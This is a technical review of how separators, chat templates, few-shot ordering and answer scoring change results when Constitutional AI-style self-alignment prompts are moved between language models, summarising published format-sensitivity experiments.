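# How prompt formats and chat templates affect self-alignment prompts moved from one language model to another

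## Self-alignment prompts, chat templates and what changes when the model changes

A language model computes which piece of text is likely to follow a given text. Self-alignment improves such a model's behaviour mainly with outputs, critiques or grades that a model produces from written principles, with few human labels. The best-known method is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A model answers a question written to draw out harmful advice, criticises its answer using a principle, and rewrites it. Developers then train a model on the rewritten answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used no human labels for harmfulness. People supplied only a short list of principles and some worked examples.

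Each of those steps depends on a prompt, the text that a model receives before it writes its own. A self-alignment prompt is any prompt that such a method uses for the first answer, the critique, the revision or the grading. Researchers usually write and adjust these prompts on one model, the source model, and others later run them on a different one, the target model. The sentences in the prompt stay the same, but the prompt format may not. The format is everything that can change without affecting the prompt's meaning, such as separators, spacing, capitals and numbering. Human readers skip over most of these details, but a language model receives them as input, and its developers may have trained it on one arrangement of them.

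### Base models, instruction-tuned models and templates

A base model is trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model is further trained to answer requests, usually in one fixed layout. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may extend the pattern by asking the same question about Germany and then Italy, while an instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. To get usable answers from a base model, researchers commonly put few-shot examples in the prompt, which are worked examples for the model to follow. These examples also help with instruction-tuned models when the output has to follow a particular format.

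Both kinds of model receive text as numbers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A special token is a reserved symbol in that vocabulary that marks, for example, the start of a text or the end of a turn. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the token that opens a message is number 200006.

An instruction-tuned model has learned from conversations in which special tokens separate the speakers, so software converts each new conversation into the same pattern before the model reads it. The chat template is this model-specific pattern of role labels and special tokens. The usual roles are system, for standing instructions; user, for the person; and assistant, for the model's replies. After the last message, the template typically opens an assistant turn and leaves it empty. The model fills this turn because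 it is still only continuing a sequence, and generation ends when it produces the end-of-turn token. Without that opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

Models built from the same base model can use different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were both fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, yet they mark their turns differently, and Hugging Face expects "drastically worse performance" from either one with the wrong markers. OpenAI likewise warns in its gpt-oss guide that the models will not work correctly outside their own format. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* says that the instruction-tuned models' format must be reproduced exactly, while the Llama 3 base models have no prompt format. These warnings come from people who build or distribute the models and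 presumably know them well, but none includes a measurement of how much performance drops.

### One critique request in four formats

Take a short critique request, "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful", cut down from one that Bai and colleagues used. The question and the first answer stand before it, in the same format. Prepared for four kinds of model, the request looks like this:

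| Format | What surrounds the request, from left to right | How the markers reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transcript | Blank line, the label "Human:", the request, blank line, the label "Assistant:" | As ordinary words and punctuation |
| ChatML | Message-start token, the word "user", line break, the request, message-end token, line break, message-start token, the word "assistant", line break | Start and end markers as special tokens, role names as ordinary words |
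| Llama 3 | Header-start token, the word "user", header-end token, blank line, the request, end-of-turn token, then the same header with the word "assistant" | Header and end-of-turn markers as special tokens, role names as ordinary words |
| Mistral, first tokenizer version | Space, instruction-opening marker, space, the request, space, instruction-closing marker | As ordinary text; later versions have a special token for each marker |

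The plain transcript needs no special tokens, so it also works with a base model. Anthropic's older API took prompts in this layout too. ChatML comes from OpenAI, which trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on its tokens, according to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* specifies the Llama 3 layout down to the line breaks, with an additional special token at the start of the text. The Mistral layout has no assistant label, so only the marker that closes the user's message shows that a reply is due.

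The model receives each version of the prompt as a sequence of numbers, and these sequences differ more than the table suggests. If someone pastes the ChatML version into Llama 3, the tokenizer splits ChatML's markers into fragments of ordinary text because the Llama 3 vocabulary has no entry for them. The model then receives brackets and letters where its training data had a turn boundary. The spaces around the markers also matter. Mistral AI's *Tokenization* lists successive tokenizer versions with fewer and fewer of these spaces, until none remain. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* reports that users of the early models got better results after adjusting the whitespace themselves.

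Chat templates also lack roles for the critique and revision requests, which each had their own label, distinct from "Human:", in Constitutional AI's transcript. When Hugging Face moved the method to Mistral 7B, its team put the critique request in a user turn and the critique in an assistant turn. This is the natural choice, but it means the model now receives a complaint from the person it is talking to. The phrase "the assistant's last response" also reads oddly when the request is addressed to the assistant.

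Many researchers would put the principle in the system prompt, but models differ in how they handle one. Gemma 2 has no system role. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, which covers Gemma 3 and earlier models, allows only a user and a model role, and tells developers to put system-level instructions in the first user turn. Mistral's software attaches the system prompt to the first user message under the first tokenizer version and to the last user message under the next two. In a conversation that goes from a harmful question to a critique request to a revision request, the principle would therefore appear beside the question on one Mistral model and beside the revision request on another. With gpt-oss, what other formats call the system prompt goes in a developer message, because the system message holds details such as the date and the reasoning effort.

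Prompt formats also change between versions of the same model family. Gemma 4 has a system role and new turn markers, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, and Meta lists different headers and a different end-of-turn token for Llama 4 than for Llama 3. Anthropic now marks its plain-transcript interface as deprecated and incompatible with future models, so anyone who wants to run the 2022 prompts on a new Claude model has to convert them first.

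### The parts of a self-alignment pipeline

A typical pipeline has six parts that depend on prompts or on the shape of what comes back.

1. The first answer. A model receives a question, often one that invites a harmful reply. If it refuses, there is little left to correct.
2. The principle, a rule in ordinary language. It is not a step in itself, but its wording goes into the prompts for critique, revision and grading.
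3. The critique, in which the model names what is wrong with the first answer.
4. The revision, in which the model rewrites the answer. Some pipelines repeat the critique and the revision several times.
5. The grade. A judge prompt asks a model to grade an answer or to choose between answers. Bai and colleagues presented two answers as options A and B and took the probability that the grading model gave to each.
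6. The extraction program. This is ordinary code that cuts the wanted part out of each output, whether a revised answer or a letter, and files it. A parse failure is an output from which the program cannot extract the expected part, whatever its content.

Errors in extracting the model's outputs are easy to overlook, and they can change what the trained model learns. Suppose a target model is asked to critique its answer to a question about a neighbour's wifi, and it writes both the critique and a rewritten answer in the same turn. The program stores all of it as the critique. When the program then requests a revision, the rewritten answer is already in the conversation, so the model just comments that the new version no longer contains illegal advice. The program stores this comment as the revision and reports no parse failure, because it found text where it expected text. It then discards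 the critique and adds the original question, paired with the comment, to the training set. A model trained on enough such pairs learns to answer similar questions with comments on a response that nobody has seen.

The example is made up, but its elements come from real cases. Bai and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision, or the reverse, and they addressed this by adding few-shot examples in a uniform format. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) describes a milder case from the Mistral 7B port, in which revisions could open with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response". Unless someone removes the phrase, the next model learns to include it in its answers. Joining the original prompt to the revised response can also cause problems when the format is correct. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a LessWrong forum post, describes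 both the critique and the revision in one example as productive, yet the original prompt and the revised response together still made a harmful text.

Strict filters replace this problem with another. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan, 2026) describes generating synthetic training problems under simple rules that stop and discard a sample as soon as they detect an arithmetic inconsistency, a sign of hallucination or a formatting violation. In a self-alignment pipeline, a rule against formatting violations would exclude the misplaced remark if it recognised it. It would also discard sound revisions in an unfamiliar layout, so the remaining data would lean towards questions the target model happened to answer in the expected format.

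Newer models add another way for the extraction to fail. The gpt-oss models write their reasoning into a separate channel before the final answer, and OpenAI cautions that this reasoning does not meet the same safety standards as the answer. A program that stores everything after the assistant marker, which would have been reasonable in 2023, would save the reasoning as part of the revision. Turning reasoning off does not always prevent this, because Google reports that its larger Gemma 4 models occasionally open a reasoning channel even then.

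### Porting a method

A method can be moved to a new model by a verbatim port, which leaves its prompts unchanged apart from any chat template the new model requires, or by a re-tuned port, which adjusts the prompts to that model. Hugging Face's work on Mistral 7B combines elements of both. The team kept Anthropic's principles but wrote new few-shot examples because it considered the underlying models quite different. Bai and colleagues had done some re-tuning within their own project. When they replaced a base model with an instruction-tuned one as the grader, they rewrote the grading prompt as a conversation because that suited the new grader better.

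When the model changes, the tokenizer and chat template nearly always change too. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment that varies only the role attached to a passage and keeps the passage identical to the byte. Because each model family builds the same role from different tokens, the paper has to record the exact opening and closing tags for every model. A careless conversion can also duplicate special tokens that the template already adds, which Hugging Face notes hurts performance.

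Default system prompts are harder to spot. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the LLaDA and Dream model families and documents that Dream's tokenizer inserts a system message telling the model it is a helpful assistant, while LLaDA's inserts none. The two families therefore receive different text even when an experimenter sends them the same message.

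A model's earlier safety training matters more for self-alignment than for most uses of a prompt. Bai and colleagues started from a model trained only to be helpful, and Hugging Face looked for a chat model "preferably with no alignment baked in". If the target model already declines most harmful questions, the critique has little to find, so a small gain is weak evidence against the method. Even when the first answers are harmful, models fail at different steps. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 mostly failed to detect the harm during the critique, though both scored relatively well on a safety benchmark. Llama 3.1 often detected it, but then added warnings to the revision and left the harmful content in. These models differ in both template and training, so the comparison cannot show which is responsible.

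The new model is usually a different size too, most often smaller. Constitutional AI used a model with about 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, ran the workflow on Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion, and saw clear signs of model collapse, a breakdown in the quality of a model trained on generated text. Zhang suspects that small models do not write well enough to learn from their own output. Size may also affect how much a given prompt helps. In the 2022 Constitutional AI experiments, asking for a critique before the revision improved harmlessness scores for the smaller models but made no noticeable difference for the large ones.

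Finally, decoding settings control how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities and when it stops. Bai and colleagues always sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities as the model computed them; a lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. The sample code in Hugging Face's port limits each output to 200 tokens, which is enough for a short revision but not a long one. gpt-oss also has a reasoning level, which defaults to medium.

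When a self-alignment method is moved to another model, researchers need to know how much performance is lost and whether the method or the prompt is responsible. They can measure the loss by varying the format on a single model, which gives the spread, or by comparing the borrowed prompt with the target model's own best prompt, which gives the transfer gap. A poor result from a verbatim port is weak evidence about the cause, because the method may not work on the target or the prompt may not suit it. Re-tuning the prompts for the same target helps separate these explanations, since only the prompts change. However, it risks prompt overfitting, in which a gain depends on a prompt fitted to one model or test set and shrinks on others. The source model's original result may also partly reflect overfitting, in which case some of the performance that seems to be lost in the move never came from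 the method.

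## Experiments that vary separators, spacing and examples

An experimenter can test whether format matters by running one model on a set of questions with one prompt, then changing only the colons or line breaks and running the test again. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the format caused the change. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2021. Most used classification tasks and models that have long since been replaced, so the older figures below show what could happen with those models but do not predict what a current one will do.

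### How FormatSpread works

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a tool that uses a grammar to generate prompt formats with the same meaning, then searches for the best and worst of them.

The grammar builds a format from fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Another string, such as a line break or two vertical bars, joins the fields. Where the prompt lists options, the grammar also sets the numbering (1, A, a, I) and the brackets around each number. It can change a descriptor's capitalization but must keep its words, so "Passage:" can become "PASSAGE -" but not "Text:". Two formats are equivalent if they arrange the same descriptors in the same structure.

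Sclar and colleagues wanted formats that an ordinary user might plausibly write without trying to make the model fail, so they added further rules. Separators that match in the original prompt must change together. If the option labels change from A and B to I and II, the instruction above them must change too, so that it refers only to answers on the list.

Given formats p₁ to pₙ and a test set D, with m(pᵢ, D) as the accuracy under format pᵢ, the spread is

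max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D),

with both extremes taken over all n formats. Measuring this directly is expensive. With 320 formats and 1,000 questions, a single task needs 320,000 answers from the model.

FormatSpread therefore treats the search like a gambler's problem of finding the slot machine that pays out most in as few plays as possible, and uses a method called Thompson sampling. For every format, the program keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible accuracy is. Every curve starts out centred on the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round, the program draws one random value from every curve, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's curve. For example, if the original format scores 50%, each curve starts as Beta(5, 5). If a format then gets 14 of its first 20 questions right, its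 curve becomes Beta(19, 11), which has a mean of 63%, and the program will pick it more often. The program uses half its budget this way, then uses the other half to look for the worst format by picking the lowest draws.

With a budget of 51,200 answers for 320 formats, the search came within one accuracy point of the true spread, while splitting the same budget equally among the formats came within four points.

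### The size of the spread

Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice and 34 were other kinds of classification. For each task, they kept the few-shot examples and their order the same. They usually scored a model by checking whether it gave the correct option a higher probability than the other valid options.

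With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models tested. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Several spreads exceeded 70 points, and on LLaMA-2-13B (13 billion parameters) the spread reached 76. Neither instruction tuning nor additional examples removed the effect.

For GPT-3.5, which they could reach only through OpenAI's interface, they searched 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The open models had a median of 7.5, but GPT-3.5 was probably a good deal steadier relative to them than the two medians suggest, because it was tested on more formats and scored more strictly. Adding formats can raise the spread but never lower it, and by the paper's estimate, going from 10 formats to 20 would raise it by five points or more on about 17% of tasks. The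 stricter scoring rule, which required the output to begin with the expected answer, produced larger spreads when applied to the open models. LLaMA-2-70B, tested with the same search of 320 formats but the more lenient scoring, had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6.

Spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, but someone who ports a prompt uses one format, which usually falls somewhere in between. When Sclar and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 500 formats on each of 30 tasks, the median standard deviation was about four points. That is a better estimate of the ordinary risk of an unlucky format than the 76-point spread, though four points can still be as large as the gain a paper reports for a new method.

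Very small edits produced some of the large differences. In the paper's example with LLaMA-2-7B, the task is to decide whether a passage contains a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four labels would give around 25%, so at 4.3% the model was probably assigning most passages the same wrong label. Under the stricter scoring rule, the version with colons scored higher, at 61.2% against 33.2%. Some critics therefore argue that scoring inflates the measured spread.

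### Why a good format is hard to predict

Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks to see whether individual formatting choices had consistent effects, which would let developers learn the good ones and reuse them. In 43% of tasks, at least two choices of separator after the descriptor gave clearly different accuracies regardless of the rest of the format. The share was 3% for capitalization and zero for the brackets around option numbers. These details could still matter a great deal in a particular format, but their effect depended on the rest of that format.

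Another test followed chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. If accuracy changed smoothly, it would tend to keep rising or keep falling along the chain. Three unrelated numbers do so a third of the time, since two of their six possible orders are monotonic, and the measured shares were close to that, at 32.4% for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. Even if each detail had a fixed effect and the effects simply added up, edits to two different details would both raise or both lower accuracy about half the time. The result therefore suggests that accuracy after each edit was close to a new random draw. Some of this may be noise, because each format was tested on only 250 questions and most single edits had small effects. Either way, for anyone making a re-tuned port, changing one detail at a time and keeping whatever improves the score is a poor way to search,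 and trying a varied sample of complete formats is safer.

A format's performance on one model was also a poor guide to its performance on another. Sclar and colleagues took pairs of formats and checked whether the better one on LLaMA-2-7B was also the better one on LLaMA-2-13B. It was in 57% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 61% between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. The Falcon comparison is directly relevant to self-alignment, where people often run prompts written for a base model on an instruction-tuned one.

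Changing the prompt format can also reverse comparisons between models. When one of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, a different format put the loser ahead by at least two points with probability 0.141. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so an experimenter who used only one of the formats would have reported a significant result that the other format contradicted. A study that uses one fixed critique prompt to decide which of two models is the better critic could likewise reach a conclusion that another format would reverse.

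### The order and separation of few-shot examples

FormatSpread kept the few-shot examples fixed. An earlier paper, *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), varied only their order. The team tested all 24 possible orders of four labelled examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. When the models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, the same as guessing. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% on the 0.8-billion-parameter version.

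They then ranked the 24 orders on each model and compared the rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was 0.05.

That rank correlation does not measure the transfer gap, which may be tiny in one direction and large in the other. The larger model averaged 93.9% on film reviews with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so its ranking of the orders may have been mostly noise. Moving the small model's best order to the large model would have lost very little accuracy. The small model had a standard deviation of 10.7 points, so moving an order in the opposite direction would have been much riskier. Self-alignment prompts are mostly moved in that riskier direction, from a larger model to a smaller one.

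Lu and colleagues also found that with the bad orders, the model usually gave nearly every input the same label. This suggested a remedy that needs no labelled data. They had the model generate new inputs, ran each order on them, and kept the orders whose predicted labels were most evenly balanced. On film reviews, this raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 1.5B from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method suits self-alignment, although it assumes that the right answers are roughly balanced.

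Adding examples does not reliably reduce sensitivity to their order. Lu and colleagues still found high variation when they added examples, and *Order Matters* (2025), which separates the effect of ordering from the effect of choosing different examples, stresses that it is hard to find orders that work universally. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that, with Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 14B, order had little effect on ordinary classification once the prompt held many examples. On reasoning tasks, where each example includes worked steps, the variation between five random orders grew as examples were added. The demonstrations in Constitutional AI, which show a full critique followed by a revision, are more like worked reasoning than labelled film reviews, so adding more of them may also increase the variation.

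The character that separates examples in a prompt can change a model's score. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, with every model's own chat template in place. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, varied across separators by 16.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B, 18.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B and 45.6 for GPT-4o.

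GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 separators but scored 33.0% when a question mark separated the examples. That one low score accounts for more than half of the variance, so its scores with most of the other separators must have been fairly close together. The spread also varied with the exam. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spreads of the four open models ran from 1.8 to 10.5 points. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt that named the separator, Llama-3.1-70B's average score on a test of common-sense questions rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on data with randomly varied separators did not help.

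### Templates that do not carry over

*Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) tested transfer between models more broadly, with 21 models and four classification datasets. In the paper, "template" means the way a prompt lays out its examples, not a chat template. The templates also vary the labels, so "sentiment: positive" can become "It was positive." This changes some of the words, so it goes a little beyond format in the strict sense.

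They ranked 30 templates on each model, took the top ten, and divided the number of templates two models shared by the number that appeared in either list. A value above 0.5 requires at least seven shared templates. Two lists drawn at random would share three or four, for a value of about 0.2. Only a few pairs of models passed 0.5 on any dataset, and pairs from the same family did not always do so. Even for a single model, adding examples to the prompt changed which templates ranked highest.

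Voronov and colleagues then tested published methods for choosing better few-shot examples. The inventors of each method had tested it with only one template, which differed from method to method. Averaged over ten random templates, the methods often did worse than picking examples at random. The new tests did not copy the original set-ups exactly, which may explain part of the difference, but the methods were also highly sensitive to the template when the team reproduced them as published. Some of the gains originally credited to the methods may have come from a template that happened to work well.

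They addressed this by running each question through five templates and averaging the resulting probabilities. On film reviews with two examples, this raised LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy from 83% to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 14 points to one. Each answer then takes five times as much computation. The method works for a grader that chooses between A and B, but there is no obvious way to average five written critiques.

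Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, varied the grammar and synonyms in prompts but kept the layout the same. OPT 30b, an open model from Meta, averaged 82.3% accuracy when questions about film reviews began with "may" and 66.0% when the same questions began with "might". As in the layout experiments, prompts transferred poorly between models.

### Plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON

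*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tests four OpenAI models on layouts that developers choose between in practice. It presents the same prompt content as plain text, as Markdown (with headings and bullet points), and as YAML and JSON, two formats that programs use for data. The table gives the results for three of the models on MMLU and on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. The fourth, a GPT-3.5 variant that accepts longer inputs, behaved almost exactly like the GPT-3.5 model shown.

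| Model | MMLU, best | MMLU, worst | HumanEval, best | HumanEval, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (0613) | JSON, 59.7% | Markdown, 50.0% | JSON, 59.8% | Plain text, 40.2% |
| GPT-4 (32k-0613) | Markdown, 81.3% | JSON, 77.8% | Plain text, 76.2% | JSON, 22.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (1106-preview) | Markdown, 81.2% | JSON, 73.9% | Markdown, 86.6% | Plain text, 82.9% |

Some transfer gaps can be calculated from these figures. JSON was the best format for GPT-3.5 on both tests. A developer who tuned on GPT-3.5 and kept JSON for GPT-4 would have had a gap of −3.5 points on MMLU and −54 points on HumanEval. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gap would have been −7.3 points on MMLU and no worse than −3.7 on HumanEval. The loss from moving between the same two models could therefore be small or very large, depending on the task. GPT-4 can write 76% of the HumanEval programs, so its fall to 22% with JSON suggests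 a problem with the form of its output rather than with its programming ability.

He and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo withstands format changes better than the earlier models. This is true for HumanEval but mostly not for code translation. In translation from C# to Java, the spread across formats was 15.0 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-3.5.

Experimenters can also vary the answer format they request. This changes the task slightly, since the model now has to produce the format as well as read it. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) compared five such requests on four open models from 2024 and earlier. The average difference between the best and worst requests ranged from 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B to 76.3 for Phi-4, and parse failures accounted for most of the difference. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that requests for JSON, XML, LaTeX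 or Markdown substantially reduced the quality of both reasoning and writing in open-weight models. Most of the loss came from the instruction itself, before any software constrained the output. Letting the model answer freely and reformat afterwards recovered most of the loss. Most recent closed models lost little or nothing.

### Measurements on models from 2026

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, the newest experiment of this kind, Eliav (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. Eliav wrote the same content as Markdown, plain text, continuous prose and a table, and then increased the amount of content.

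In one experiment, models had to write a short essay while obeying between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word limit, a fixed closing sentence or a list of forbidden words. A program checked every rule. Switching between Markdown and plain text changed the share of obeyed rules by at most about five percentage points, and for some models the better format depended on the number of rules. The number of rules mattered far more than the format. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules but in none with 80, and no model obeyed all 80 in more than 2% of essays. Shortening a long constitution might therefore help more than changing its layout.

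The one large exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 40 rules, it scored 18 points lower when the rules were written as prose than when they were in plain text. The affected replies often contained no essay, only the end of what appeared to be the model's private check of the rules.

Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message often had a larger effect than changing their format. With 160 rules, the move raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 8.7 points on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5. Anyone porting a system prompt to a model without a system role has to make this move.

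Eliav's other experiment placed facts about thousands of invented star systems, guilds and creatures in the prompt and asked the models to recall some of them. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every format scored at or near 100%. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts from plain text and between 82% and 87% from the other three formats, even though the plain version was the shortest. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, at 87%, and worst with Markdown and prose, at 67%. Many of its errors with Markdown were refusals to answer for lack of information rather than wrong facts. Each percentage comes from 20 questions asked three times, so small differences between formats mean little, but Claude Haiku 4.5's 48-point gap is hard to attribute to chance.

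These results suggest that newer models are still sensitive to format, but less so on short prompts than the huge spreads of 2023 would imply. In Eliav's tests, the large effects appeared when a prompt had so many rules or so much text that the model was near a limit. Most critique prompts are short, but a pipeline that puts a long constitution, several worked examples and a conversation into one prompt comes closer to such limits, especially with a small target model.

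### From classification to critique and revision

None of these experiments had a model criticise an answer against a principle and then rewrite it. They are most relevant to grading, because Sclar and colleagues scored most of their tasks by comparing probabilities, much as Constitutional AI's grader chose between options A and B. If a separator made a grader favour one letter, the grader would fail in the way that Lu and colleagues saw with badly ordered examples, and the error would enter the training data as a preference.

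There is less evidence on written output. Sclar and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B on 17 tasks that required a sentence or so of text, such as continuing a story, and compared the results with reference answers on two scales from 0 to 1. One scale counts shared word sequences, and the other uses a language model to judge similarity. With five examples in the prompt, a quarter of the tasks had a spread across formats of about 0.09 or more on either scale. The format clearly changed what the model wrote, but it is harder to tell whether it made the writing worse, because a good sentence can differ from the reference. The researchers caution that a lower score on such scales need not mean a real loss.

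Critiques are even harder to compare across formats, because a critique can be longer, more polite or differently organised under another format and still identify the same harm. To measure how much a critique prompt's results vary with format, an experimenter would need initial answers with known faults, several equivalent formats of the request, and a count of the faults the model finds under each. For revisions, the experimenter would count the faults that remain in the new answer.

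## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring

Every spread reported so far is a difference between two scores, and each score depends on the marking program as well as the model. If a new format leads a model to write "Option B" instead of "B", and the program recognises only "B", measured accuracy falls even though the model's choice has not changed. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors of this kind explain much of the sensitivity that earlier papers attribute to models. If this is right, a prompt may move between models better than the format experiments suggest.

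### How a program marks an answer

Sclar and colleagues used likelihood scoring for most of FormatSpread's tasks. Under this method, the model writes nothing, and the program takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. This takes little compute and always yields an answer, but not necessarily the one the model would have written. For example, one template in *Flaw or Artifact?* includes an instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". The likely next word is then "I", so a program that compares the letters A to D at that position is comparing four small probabilities.

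In rigid matching, the model writes out a response. A program then searches the text for a fixed pattern such as "Final answer:" and compares what follows with the correct answer, often word by word. By one common measure of word overlap, "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the correct answer is "50 years".

A judge model instead receives the question, the correct answer and the response, and judges whether the response matches the correct answer in meaning. This is much easier than grading in Constitutional AI, where the judge has no correct answer to compare with and the wording of its own prompt can change its judgment.

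### The re-scoring experiment

Hua and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase the original prompts, so the templates mostly vary the instruction's wording as well as its format. Gemini 2.0 Flash served as the judge.

The two scoring methods differed most for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The judge also reduced the variation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, cutting the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 and raising average accuracy from 37% to 56%.

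They also checked whether different templates rank the models in the same order. The table gives the average rank correlation over all pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order every time.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring or matching | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
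| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not available |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | not available | not available | 0.81 |

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks (the top three rows), likelihood scoring covered only the four open models, so its rankings should be compared with the judge's rankings of those same four. Adding the three closed models makes the rankings look steadier. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, the closed models score well above the open ones on average, so they tend to rank highest whichever template is used. When the judge scores only the four open models, the correlation on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rises only to 0.50. Part of the remaining instability may be noise, since GPQA Diamond has just 198 questions and a few answers can reorder models of similar ability.

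On MATH, the rule-based program did as well as the judge. The program simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so a carefully written program can apparently replace a judge where answers have a standard form. The MATH templates also differed only slightly, in their few-shot examples and in short labels such as "Problem" and "Task", and none required a different form of answer.

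The multiple-choice results are imperfect evidence about scoring alone. Only the judge needs written answers, so switching between it and likelihood scoring changes how the model answers as well as how the answers are marked. The larger spreads that Sclar and colleagues saw under strict marking of written answers help a little, since they suggest that having the model write its answers does not by itself remove the sensitivity.

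Hua and colleagues also had three students mark by hand one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. This share ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA. Because one deviation in twelve is enough to fail this test, the researchers reasonably treat the result as a sign of stability. Still, the template changed the outcome for about a quarter of the questions, even with human marking. On ARC-Challenge the share that changed was 14%, though Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly moved, so gains on some questions evidently cancelled losses on others. Such changes matter for self-alignment even when the average is stable, because the pipeline trains on individual outputs.

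### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Benchmarks usually give zero both for a wrong answer and for one that the scoring program cannot read. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) separated these cases for 36 open models, which they told to end each response with "Final answer:" and the answer. They compared a pattern-matching program with a judge model whose verdicts agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On open-ended mathematics, the program underrated Llama-3 70B by 30 points, 29 of which came from answers it could not find. On questions about a passage, it found nearly every answer from Gemma-3 27B but still underrated the model by 29 points, and many of the answers were too wordy to match the reference.

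Scoring errors like these lower a score, but they add to the spread only if they are more common under some formats than others. Mehta's *Format Sensitivity Index* compared answer formats across 140,000 outputs and found clear differences in the share the scoring program could read. For Phi-4, that share differed by 97 percentage points between the best and worst formats. When Phi-4 was asked for JSON, 85% of its outputs opened with a Markdown code marker, the program could read under 3% of its outputs, and accuracy was 0.7%. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the readable share differed by only 0.3 points, and accuracy was almost as steady.

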